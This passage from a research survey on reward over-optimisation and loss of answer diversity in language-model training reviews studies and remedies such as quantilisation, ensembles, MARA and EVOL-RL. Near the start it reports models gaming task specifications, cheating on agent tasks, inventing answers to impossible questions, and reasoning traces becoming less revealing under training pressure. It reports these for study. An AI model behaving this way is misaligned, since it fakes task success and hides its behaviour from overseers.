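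The written reasoning had served as a measure of the model's behaviour, but it became less informative once training put pressure on it, much as Goodhart's law predicts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Unlike the sycophancy update, which made the model's answers worse, this mistake made it harder to find out what the model was doing.

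Models from more than one company take shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 did it most and Claude models did it least. The models differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from the ranking alone which part of their training made the difference.

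*Why do models task game* reports that, across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also more often invented plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that does not exist. Rewarding answers that merely look complete could cause both behaviours, but so could a developer's general priorities, and the correlation is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

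### How similar are deployed models' answers?

To test whether models can produce fewer kinds of answer, which none of these cases shows, researchers have asked deployed models the same open-ended question many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models this way and reported 25 in detail. They used 100 requests based on real conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses per request from each model.

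The similarity of responses was measured with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses drawn at random from the whole collection had an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

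Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, although this is weak evidence of convergence because they belong to the same family. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case, which is more surprising because they come from different companies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are a poor baseline, because two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto, whatever ideas they contain. They instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the measure explains part of the reported sameness but not all of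 it.

They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models, then had a language model label the comparisons in all 750 responses and in 2,150 responses that the original researchers had collected from 43 models.

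| | Newer models | Original researchers' responses |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The effective number of metaphors in the newer responses, calculated from entropy like Yu, Li and Wu's effective number of methods, was 6.2. But 132 of those responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. The answers to this request are therefore very concentrated, although there is no second large cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this result exaggerates the general problem.

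Neither study has a human baseline, and many people might also compare time to a river. The results are good evidence that deployed models give a narrow range of answers to some requests, but they cannot show that training narrowed that range, because neither study follows a model through its stages of training. Schaeffer and colleagues could also increase the measured variety by changing the prompt, which suggests that the models can still give other answers.

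### Where the sameness could come from

Jiang and colleagues consider the causes unclear, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models. Shared pretraining data is the simplest explanation for similarity between different companies' models. If people on the web compare time to a river more often than to anything else, every model trained on that text will start out making that comparison most often.

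Annotators' preferences could then strengthen it. Suppose annotators slightly prefer familiar text, so that the reward for an answer y includes an extra α·log π_ref(y), where α measures how strong this preference is. Adding this term to the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the rest of the reward. Familiarity now counts twice, once in the reference model and again in the reward. The table shows the effect on four equally good metaphors when α = 0.1.

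| | River | Weaver | Sculptor | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Optimum with β = 0.02 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 0.02% |

Two companies could converge on the river in this way without copying each other, because their annotators would strengthen the same initial favourite. How much this matters depends on α, which researchers would have to measure from real preference data.

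Reward training can narrow the range of answers even when annotators do not favour familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each of many response pairs and found that annotators often disagreed. If 13 annotators prefer one answer and 12 the other, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of log(13/12), or 0.08. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.01, the optimal policy makes the first about 3,000 times as likely as the second, although almost half of the annotators preferred the second.

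Real reward models may not accurately learn how annotators' preferences are split. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on responses that annotators disagreed about, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A reward model that exaggerates a small difference in taste would further narrow the range of responses the policy produces.

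Random drift fits the evidence less well. It could make each model repetitive, but different models would sometimes end up with different metaphors, and the river metaphor dominates in both collections. Gradient feedback reinforces whichever answer was most common at the start, so it would produce convergence if the models had the same most common answer after pretraining. Pretraining can therefore determine which answer is most common, and reward training can then make it more dominant.

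Measuring one model after each stage of training would help separate the effects of the stages. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a comparison of this kind, though for safety-related behaviour instead of diversity. Researchers took a version of Gemini that had only been through pretraining, then fine-tuned it on Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning, caused most of the properties they were interested in. This surprised them, and they warn against assuming the same of other model families. Diversity may well behave differently, but the finding is a reason to check before attributing a deployed model's habits to reinforcement learning.

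OpenAI's goblin case shows why even this comparison can mislead. If earlier models wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, a model trained on them may inherit some effects of the earlier models' rewards, even if it has had no reinforcement learning of its own.

### A development score that stopped predicting outside results

Companies have started to let AI agents run the training process, choosing the data and methods as well as producing the outputs. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. Nobody intervened between set-up and the final submission.

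In each of the system's four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked code. One repeated the standard recipe to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. A meta agent then read a summary of the results and wrote the search instructions for the next round. The system had two scores to guide it, an internal development score and its position on the competition's public leaderboard.

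| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score by only 0.01. When the system gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score for those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not fall.

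For the fourth round, the meta agent switched from asking for higher development scores to asking for changes that might lower the development score but improve the leaderboard score, such as a better balance between types of puzzle. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

This was not over-optimisation in the full sense, because the leaderboard score never fell. The proxy had stopped being a useful guide, but the system changed course before any visible harm. Shi and colleagues go too far in regarding the reversal as a discovery on the grounds that the system changed what it counted as evidence. The agents worked out when and where the development score failed, but the researchers' fixed rules, which the meta agent could not edit, already made the leaderboard authoritative and treated the gap between the two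 scores as a warning sign.

The evidence that the reversal helped is also thin. It comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated, and the improvement in the last round was 0.01. By the second round, random variation between runs was already large enough to make small gains in the development score unreliable. The system also consulted the public leaderboard after every round, which made the leaderboard a target for optimisation, although four rounds leave little room for overfitting to it.

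### Can a closed loop improve more than its benchmark scores?

Without the leaderboard, the third round would have looked like the best of the campaign. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects this problem to become general if AI systems automate AI research inside a laboratory cut off from the rest of the economy. He thinks these systems would get better at their own benchmarks without getting much better at anything else.

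Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise. The internet contains a huge record of programming work, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them, so learning those jobs from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning cannot make up for the missing data. Simulation cannot supply it either, because some of it, such as what customers will choose, comes into existence only when people act. He concludes that broad superintelligence would have to wait for companies to deploy models widely and learn from the results.

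As evidence, Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. This shows that the score overstates how many solutions are usable. To show that optimising the score becomes futile, he would also need to show that the usable fraction of accepted solutions falls as fast as the score rises. If half of the accepted solutions are usable at every level of performance, raising the acceptance rate from 40% to 80% still doubles the usable share of all solutions from 20% to 40%.

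In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will speed up AI research but doubts that the gains will compound. He argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on test data, but that a lower error does not guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when developers must avoid damaging the model's other abilities. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

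The Amazon campaign fits Lambert's account fairly well. The agents nearly matched the best human entry in a contest with one score, and their main mistake was to optimise for an even narrower score. The contest did not test whether the agents could improve a model for general use.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Such a large rise is evidence that recent progress extends beyond benchmarks with little bearing on useful work.

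The rise doesn't refute Reed's main claim, because the companies that built these models were not cut off from the economy. They had customers throughout, and he expects deployment to bring progress. The rise does count against his expectation that new abilities will arrive slowly, through laborious work on one field at a time. In March 2026, Lambert thought it unclear what models would master that year beyond programming and operating a computer by text commands. Succeeding on 41% of freelance projects is not mastery, but it is a large advance in 13 months. Two measurements are too few to tell whether the trend is linear or exponential.

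No published system has yet cleanly tested the isolated loop that Reed describes. People still audit the results in nearly all of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. A-Evolve-Training ran without human intervention, but it used the competition's leaderboard to correct its search.

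## Trials of remedies: what preserves quality and range

Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy for an imperfect scorer. A developer can optimise against it less, make it harder to exploit, train towards a different distribution of answers, or train on different problems. Some remedies that protect range leave the loop more exposed to the scorer's errors, and some that guard against those errors can reduce range.

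### Optimising less

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, so it might preserve range. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on the DAPO problems using GRPO, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@k, each averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with k at 256 for the three smaller benchmarks and 16 for the other two.

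| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% / 71.9% | 42.7% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7% / 77.0% | 48.7% / 76.6% | 44.5% / 75.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% / 55.1% | 25.1% / 43.8% | 22.0% / 47.0% |

The penalty lowered pass@1 by three to five points on every model. It raised pass@k on two of them and lowered it on the third. Part of that drop in pass@1 arises because moving probability from wrong answers to right ones also moves the policy away from the reference model, which the penalty discourages. When the researchers applied the penalty only to wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B regained about half of the lost pass@1, but its pass@k stayed the same.

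Early stopping limits optimisation without changing the reward. Yuan and colleagues, who blamed diversity loss on overtraining, tried it with a version of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. Stopping after five epochs instead of twenty raised average pass@256 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath from 75.8% to 78.4%, but lowered pass@1 by about 2.5 points.

A small set of true labels can show when to stop a self-graded loop, as 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) did in the experiment described earlier. With one attempt per problem and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so a set this size will reveal a collapse but may miss a slow decline. Detecting a loss of range as well would require many attempts per problem.

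Quantilisation, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits selection in a way that gives a guarantee. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's possible outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, in their original proportions, instead of taking the maximum. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as probable, and the rest disappear. No output's probability can grow by more than that factor, so for any kind of harm, including kinds that the scorer misses,

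expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the reference model

Suppose the reference model writes code that deletes a user's files once in 100,000 answers. With q at 1%, the quantiliser does so at most once in 1,000 answers.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it multiplies an output's probability by at most n. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantiliser therefore share a bound of 100. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the quantiliser scores slightly higher on average, at 2.67 compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Neither method is safe if the reference model already often produces harmful outputs.

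The guarantee also weakens in a loop. If each round keeps the top 10% by a fixed score and retraining reproduces that distribution exactly, three rounds leave the top 0.1% of the original outputs, and the harm bound grows from 10 times to 1,000 times. To keep the original guarantee, a developer has to measure q against the original model in every round. Even then, the bound limits harm but does not guarantee improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis of keeping the top fraction by score applies directly to a quantiliser, so heavy-tailed errors can still lower the true objective.

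### Combining several scorers

An ensemble uses several reward models, usually trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of errors that only one member makes. Conservative scoring takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the members disagree.

The normal example from the theory of selection shows how much averaging can help. The true value and each scorer's error each have a variance of 1, and the loop keeps the best of 100 outputs. The table gives the average true value of the winner.

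| Errors | One scorer | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Half the variance shared | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |

When the reward models in an ensemble share half of their error variance, adding more models cannot achieve most of the possible gain. Conservative scoring doesn't solve this. If five reward models all learned from the same raters to overrate confident answers, even the lowest of their scores is too high, and a penalty for disagreement has no effect because the models agree.

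In Wolf and colleagues' experiment on iterated RLHF, combining the reward models from all rounds helped with the larger models but made little difference with the smaller ones. The combined reward models had trained on different comparisons, so their errors should be less alike than those of models that differ only in their random initialisation. Updating the reward model with new labels can correct an error that all the combined models share, unless the raters share it too.

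Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation. Conservative scoring can also reduce range, because reward models tend to disagree most about answers unlike their training data. If the training comparisons contain few coordinate proofs, the models may disagree about them, and using the lowest score will push the policy towards the more familiar method.

### Giving rare correct answers a larger reward

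GX-Chen and colleagues traced diversity loss to the optimum of the usual objective, so their remedy changes the reward until that optimum is diverse. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It works on one batch at a time:

1. Sample a batch of answers from the current policy and score them.
2. Count an answer as good if its reward is at least a threshold τ. With a pass/fail verifier, τ can be 1. With a reward model, it can be a high percentile of the batch's rewards.
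3. Among the good answers, choose the one to which the reference model gives the highest probability. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
5. Leave the rewards of all other answers unchanged.
6. Update the policy with these rewards and the usual penalty of β per nat.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. B's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 · log 9, or 1.22. At the optimum, the ratio of A to B is

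(0.9/0.1) · exp((1 − 1.22)/0.1) = 9 · (1/9) = 1

The policy therefore gives each answer half the time, whereas the unmodified reward would have left them at 90% and 10%. If β were 0.001, B's bonus would be only 0.0022. The optimum would still be an even split, because a smaller bonus is enough to offset a weaker penalty, but training might take a long time to reach it.

To test this, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs ended up giving both answers about equally often.

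Sinha and colleagues use each answer's frequency in the current batch instead of its probability under the reference model. Their method, inverse-probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by that frequency. If a group of 16 contains 15 copies of A and one B, both correct and each with an original reward of 1, A's reward becomes 1.07 and B's becomes 16. A frequency floor of 0.2 would prevent such an extreme reward by limiting B's to 5. In theory, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

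They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known set of valid hypotheses. On its three kinds of task, the trained models found 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid hypotheses, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The first result depends heavily on group size and floor. The 44% was the best of 15 combinations of the two, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%, all above GRPO's 16%.

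A second trial, in drug design, is harder to interpret. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, inverse-probability scaling found 1,478 molecules above a reward threshold, while REINVENT, a standard method, found about one. But in an earlier trial by GX-Chen and colleagues, on a task of the same name, REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules within about 1,430 evaluations. Its failure in the second trial may therefore be due more to the set-up than to a general weakness.

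Inverse-probability scaling also preserves variety only across what the developer counts as different outcomes. In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the policy kept reaching both rewarded destinations but used only a few of the routes to each. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer and the method counts final answers as outcomes, all correct solutions count as the same outcome, so the method does nothing to preserve particular approaches such as coordinate proofs.

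Differential smoothing, a method from Gai and colleagues, raises the reward for correct answers to which the policy assigns low probability. It also penalises wrong answers more when their probability is low. In mathematics trials it beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64.

Gai and colleagues separate right from wrong answers because an ordinary entropy bonus also spreads probability over mistakes. They found that this bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles averaging 1.5 solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on Countdown, a number puzzle averaging 15.7 solutions. An entropy bonus therefore makes most sense for problems with many solutions.

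### How these rewards behave when the scorer is wrong

MARA and inverse-probability scaling can limit the damage from a small scoring error. In the earlier three-output example, where the scorer overrates C, 30 rounds of ordinary selection cut the average true value to 0.505. MARA with a threshold of 1 would treat all three outputs as equally good and give each a third of the probability, for an average of 0.83. Inverse-probability scaling would give C 37.5%, for an average of 0.81. Both methods do worse than the starting policy, which averages 0.90, but they stop a small score advantage from growing without limit.

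MARA and inverse-probability scaling do worse when the wrong answer is rare. Suppose a verifier accepts A, B and a wrong answer D, and the reference model gives D only once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary KL-regularised training would leave D as rare relative to A and B as it was in the reference model. Under either of the other two methods, the optimum gives all three answers equal probability, so a third of the answers would be wrong. Small batches would seldom contain D, which might delay this shift for a long time. But a loop that samples millions of answers will find some such errors, and these methods reward it for repeating them.

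GX-Chen and colleagues checked one MARA experiment for over-optimisation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against one reward model and scored its answers to separate test prompts with another. The average score from the second reward model was 1.17 before training, 1.28 after training with RLOO, a standard algorithm, and 1.60 after training with the better of two MARA versions. The standard errors are about 0.1, so MARA's advantage over RLOO is about two standard errors. This is mildly encouraging, but the two reward models may share errors, and the researchers report no scores from partway through training.

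### Rewarding different methods with a kernel

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a reward that takes the content of answers into account. Their framework, Distributional Creative Reasoning, adds two diversity terms to the training objective:

λ · (α·H(p) − β·Σ k(i, j)·p_i·p_j)

H is the entropy of the policy p. The kernel k(i, j) measures how similar answers i and j are, and the sum runs over all pairs, so the second term penalises a policy for concentrating on similar answers. The coefficients α, β and λ set the strength of each part, and β no longer means the KL penalty here.

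Suppose a policy can write nine versions of a proof by similar triangles and one proof by coordinates. Entropy is highest when all ten texts are equally likely, which gives the triangle method 90% of the probability. Let k be 1 for two proofs that use the same method and 0 otherwise. The sum is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 when all ten texts are equally likely, and 0.5 when the policy uses each method half the time. Writing a tenth version of the triangle proof would not reduce the penalty.

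The kernel applies only to pairs of correct answers, so the policy gains nothing from making its wrong answers more varied. The penalty must also stay smaller than the reward for correctness, which in the proof example requires λβ to be below one half. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size, and a batch of 128 answers has 8,128 pairs.

The trial used twelve artificial answers, eight of them correct and divided into three known strategies. Across a wide range of settings, the policy kept all three strategies and gave almost no probability to wrong answers, but so did a version with only the entropy term. The experiment also gave the kernel the exact grouping of answers by strategy. A real loop would have to estimate this grouping, and a poor estimate could lead it to preserve the wrong differences.

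### Training on pass@k

If users will sample many answers and check them, it seems natural to train on pass@k directly. For a problem with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, this weight is 0.06 for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.9, about 110 times as large, for one it solves 2% of the time.

For a single problem, though, pass@k training pushes the policy in the same direction as ordinary training. It rewards finding a new method no more than making the old one more reliable. If a model already solves a geometry problem half the time using similar triangles, training on pass@8 has almost no effect on that problem and won't preserve a rare proof that uses coordinates.

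Gai and colleagues tried one version of pass@k training. On mathematics problems, it raised pass@64 slightly but lowered pass@1. On Countdown, training collapsed. They point out that this kind of reward can be zero for a correct answer, which makes the updates noisier.

Yuan and colleagues cite an argument by Yu (2025) that pass@k works better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. The calculation above supports this view. A fall in pass@k is a useful warning, but rewarding pass@k does not specify what the model should explore. Once a loop trains on pass@k, developers need another measure to check whether the model's range has really grown.

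### Choosing which problems to train on

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the same weight to decide which problems still deserve an update. Because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p, it averages the weight over all the success rates that could have produced the observed number of correct answers. It treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. With k set to 16, as in their trial, the weights are:

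| Correct answers out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last column is zero because the method drops any problem whose weight falls below a small threshold.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with simpler ways to avoid overtraining. The figures are averages over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath for a 7-billion-parameter model.

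| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 38.7% | 75.8% |
| All problems, 5 epochs | 36.2% | 78.4% |
| Skip problems solved at least six times in eight | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 79.8% |

The method preserved the original model's pass@256 while keeping most of the gain in pass@1. It did not extend the model's range on these benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. Using a simple rule to skip problems worked nearly as well, so the more elaborate weights may not matter much.

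The model still has to attempt every problem before Bayesian Boundary Gating can decide which to drop, and it may need to attempt extra ones to fill a batch. The method also depends more than ordinary training on the scorer judging hard problems correctly. If an answer key is wrong, correct solutions will fail every time, and the problem will get the highest weight.

### Protecting the reference model's alternatives

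Wang and colleagues' Anchored Policy Optimization works on individual tokens. When an answer is wrong, ordinary training lowers the probability of its tokens, and most of that probability moves to tokens that were already likely. The new method adds a pull towards the reference model's eight most probable tokens at that point, excluding the token just penalised. It adds no pull when an answer is correct, so the policy can still concentrate on correct answers.

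On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method gave a pass@1 of 50.7% and a pass@k of 78.1%, compared with 48.7% and 76.6% for GRPO. Solving one extra problem on the 2024 AIME and one on the AMC accounts for most of the gain in pass@k. On Llama-3.2-3B, pass@k was 47.1%, better than GRPO's 43.8% but eight points below the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the method breaks the trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

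The method may also do less for rare alternatives than its description suggests. The researchers show that the pull on each token is proportional to its current probability, so a token at 40% receives a pull 400 times as strong as one at 0.1%. The method keeps probability within the eight tokens, but it does little to raise the probability of one that is already very unlikely.

Wang and colleagues justify the limit of eight by showing that this set contained 97.5% of the tokens in reference solutions. But a solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and if the misses were independent, only about 0.6% of 200-token solutions would stay entirely inside the set. The true restriction is less severe because many solutions have alternative wordings that would fit, but a method that begins with an unusual step could still fall outside the set.

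### Adding novelty to a majority vote

These trials of range used verifiers or other outside scorers, but *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied a diversity reward to a self-graded loop. Its method, EVOL-RL, samples 64 answers to each problem and takes a majority vote. A second model turns the reasoning in each answer into an embedding, which the method compares with the others to measure the answer's novelty. Answers that match the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and valid answers that don't match earn between −1 and −0.5. Novelty only determines where an answer falls within its band, so even an unusual minority answer earns less than any majority one.

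EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and lets the probability of high-reward answers rise further in one update. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers and tested it on the 2025 problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote alone | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Across the main comparisons, EVOL-RL beat the plain majority vote by an average of 5.3 points at pass@1 and 11.8 points at pass@16. When the model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on the 2024 AIME itself, removing either of EVOL-RL's other two parts hurt performance more than removing novelty.

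Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one sampled answer was right on problems where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45% to 38% with a plain majority vote and rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL. Preserving diversity can therefore also help when the proxy is faulty, because a wrong majority is easier to overturn while the right answer still appears among the samples.

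But EVOL-RL does not remove the main flaw of majority voting. If every response to every problem gives 1 as its final answer, all of them belong to the majority and earn at least 0.5. Their rewards then differ only because of novelty, so the loop favours the strangest reasoning that still leads to 1. The collapsed model described earlier, which wrote essentially random text followed by a stock answer, would do well under this reward. Zhou and colleagues did not train on DAPO, the dataset on which that collapse occurred.

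### Can a loop over-optimise diversity itself?

A novelty score is another proxy, and a model might raise its score by changing its wording while keeping the same method. This is a reasonable worry because the average answer under EVOL-RL grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens between steps 40 and 105, while answers under the plain vote shrank slightly. The extra text could contain useful reasoning, or it could be an easy way to make answers look different.

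To test this objection, Zhou and colleagues had a larger language model compare pairs of correct solutions. It judged that 11.1% of pairs used different mathematical approaches before training and 22.2% did afterwards. This is the most direct test among these trials, but it had only 25 eligible pairs before training and 51 afterwards. The increase could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence exploratory. They also showed that their embeddings separated solutions with different final answers, but this is easier than separating two methods that reach the same answer.

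GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment shows how much results can differ between measures of diversity. The first column below shows variety in short runs of words, the second shows variety in meaning, measured using embeddings, and the third shows the number of distinct kinds of answer.

| | Wording | Meaning | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
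| MARA, better version | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Training with RLOO made the wording more varied but reduced variety in meaning, so a developer who measured only wording would have concluded that ordinary training increased diversity. MARA produced more kinds of answer but did not restore variety in meaning. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, but this is true of only some measures of diversity.

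The drug-design results show a similar split. On one task, MARA found 4% more distinct high-reward molecules than REINVENT, but the count of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59. MARA's formula gives equal weight to individual outputs, so it doesn't favour a new family of molecules over another variant of a familiar one. It would likewise count ten rewordings of a proof as ten different answers.

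These experiments show that diversity measures can diverge, but not how quickly a loop would exploit the difference. None of them trained a model hard on one measure while tracking a better one kept separate from training.

### Which failure each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Addresses mainly | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty and early stopping | Both, by limiting change | Lower pass@1 |
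| Quantilisation | Over-optimisation | The bound weakens with each round |
| Ensembles and conservative scoring | Over-optimisation | Shared errors remain, and unfamiliar answers may lose out |
| MARA and inverse-probability scaling | Diversity loss | Can promote rare wrong answers that the scorer accepts |
| Kernel diversity term | Diversity loss | Needs a reliable measure of similarity |
| Pass@k training and Bayesian Boundary Gating | Diversity loss | Usually lower pass@1 |
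| Anchored Policy Optimization | Diversity loss | Weak pull on tokens that have almost disappeared |
| EVOL-RL | Diversity loss, and some false majorities | Much longer answers, and a stock answer still earns a high reward |

Of the remedies covered earlier, refreshed reward models and Co-rewarding's slow teacher mainly address over-optimisation, and archives address diversity loss. Mixing in real data limits both.

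The table suggests combining remedies. MARA needs a scorer that rarely accepts a wrong answer, which an ensemble is meant to provide. But a conservative ensemble tends to reject unfamiliar answers, so it might exclude those that MARA would preserve by rewarding them if they passed. Experiments are needed to show whether the two work well together.

The EVOL-RL trial comes closest of these to measuring both failures over repeated updates. The loop trained without labels, but the researchers knew the answers and tracked accuracy, pass@16 and the presence of correct minority answers during training. On MATH-500, pass@16 rose from 89.3% to 93.9% over 180 steps, while it stayed near 88% with a plain majority vote. At eight problems per step, that run covered 1,440 problems, or just under three passes through the set. The self-graded run on DAPO did not peak until it had covered at least 6,400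 problems.
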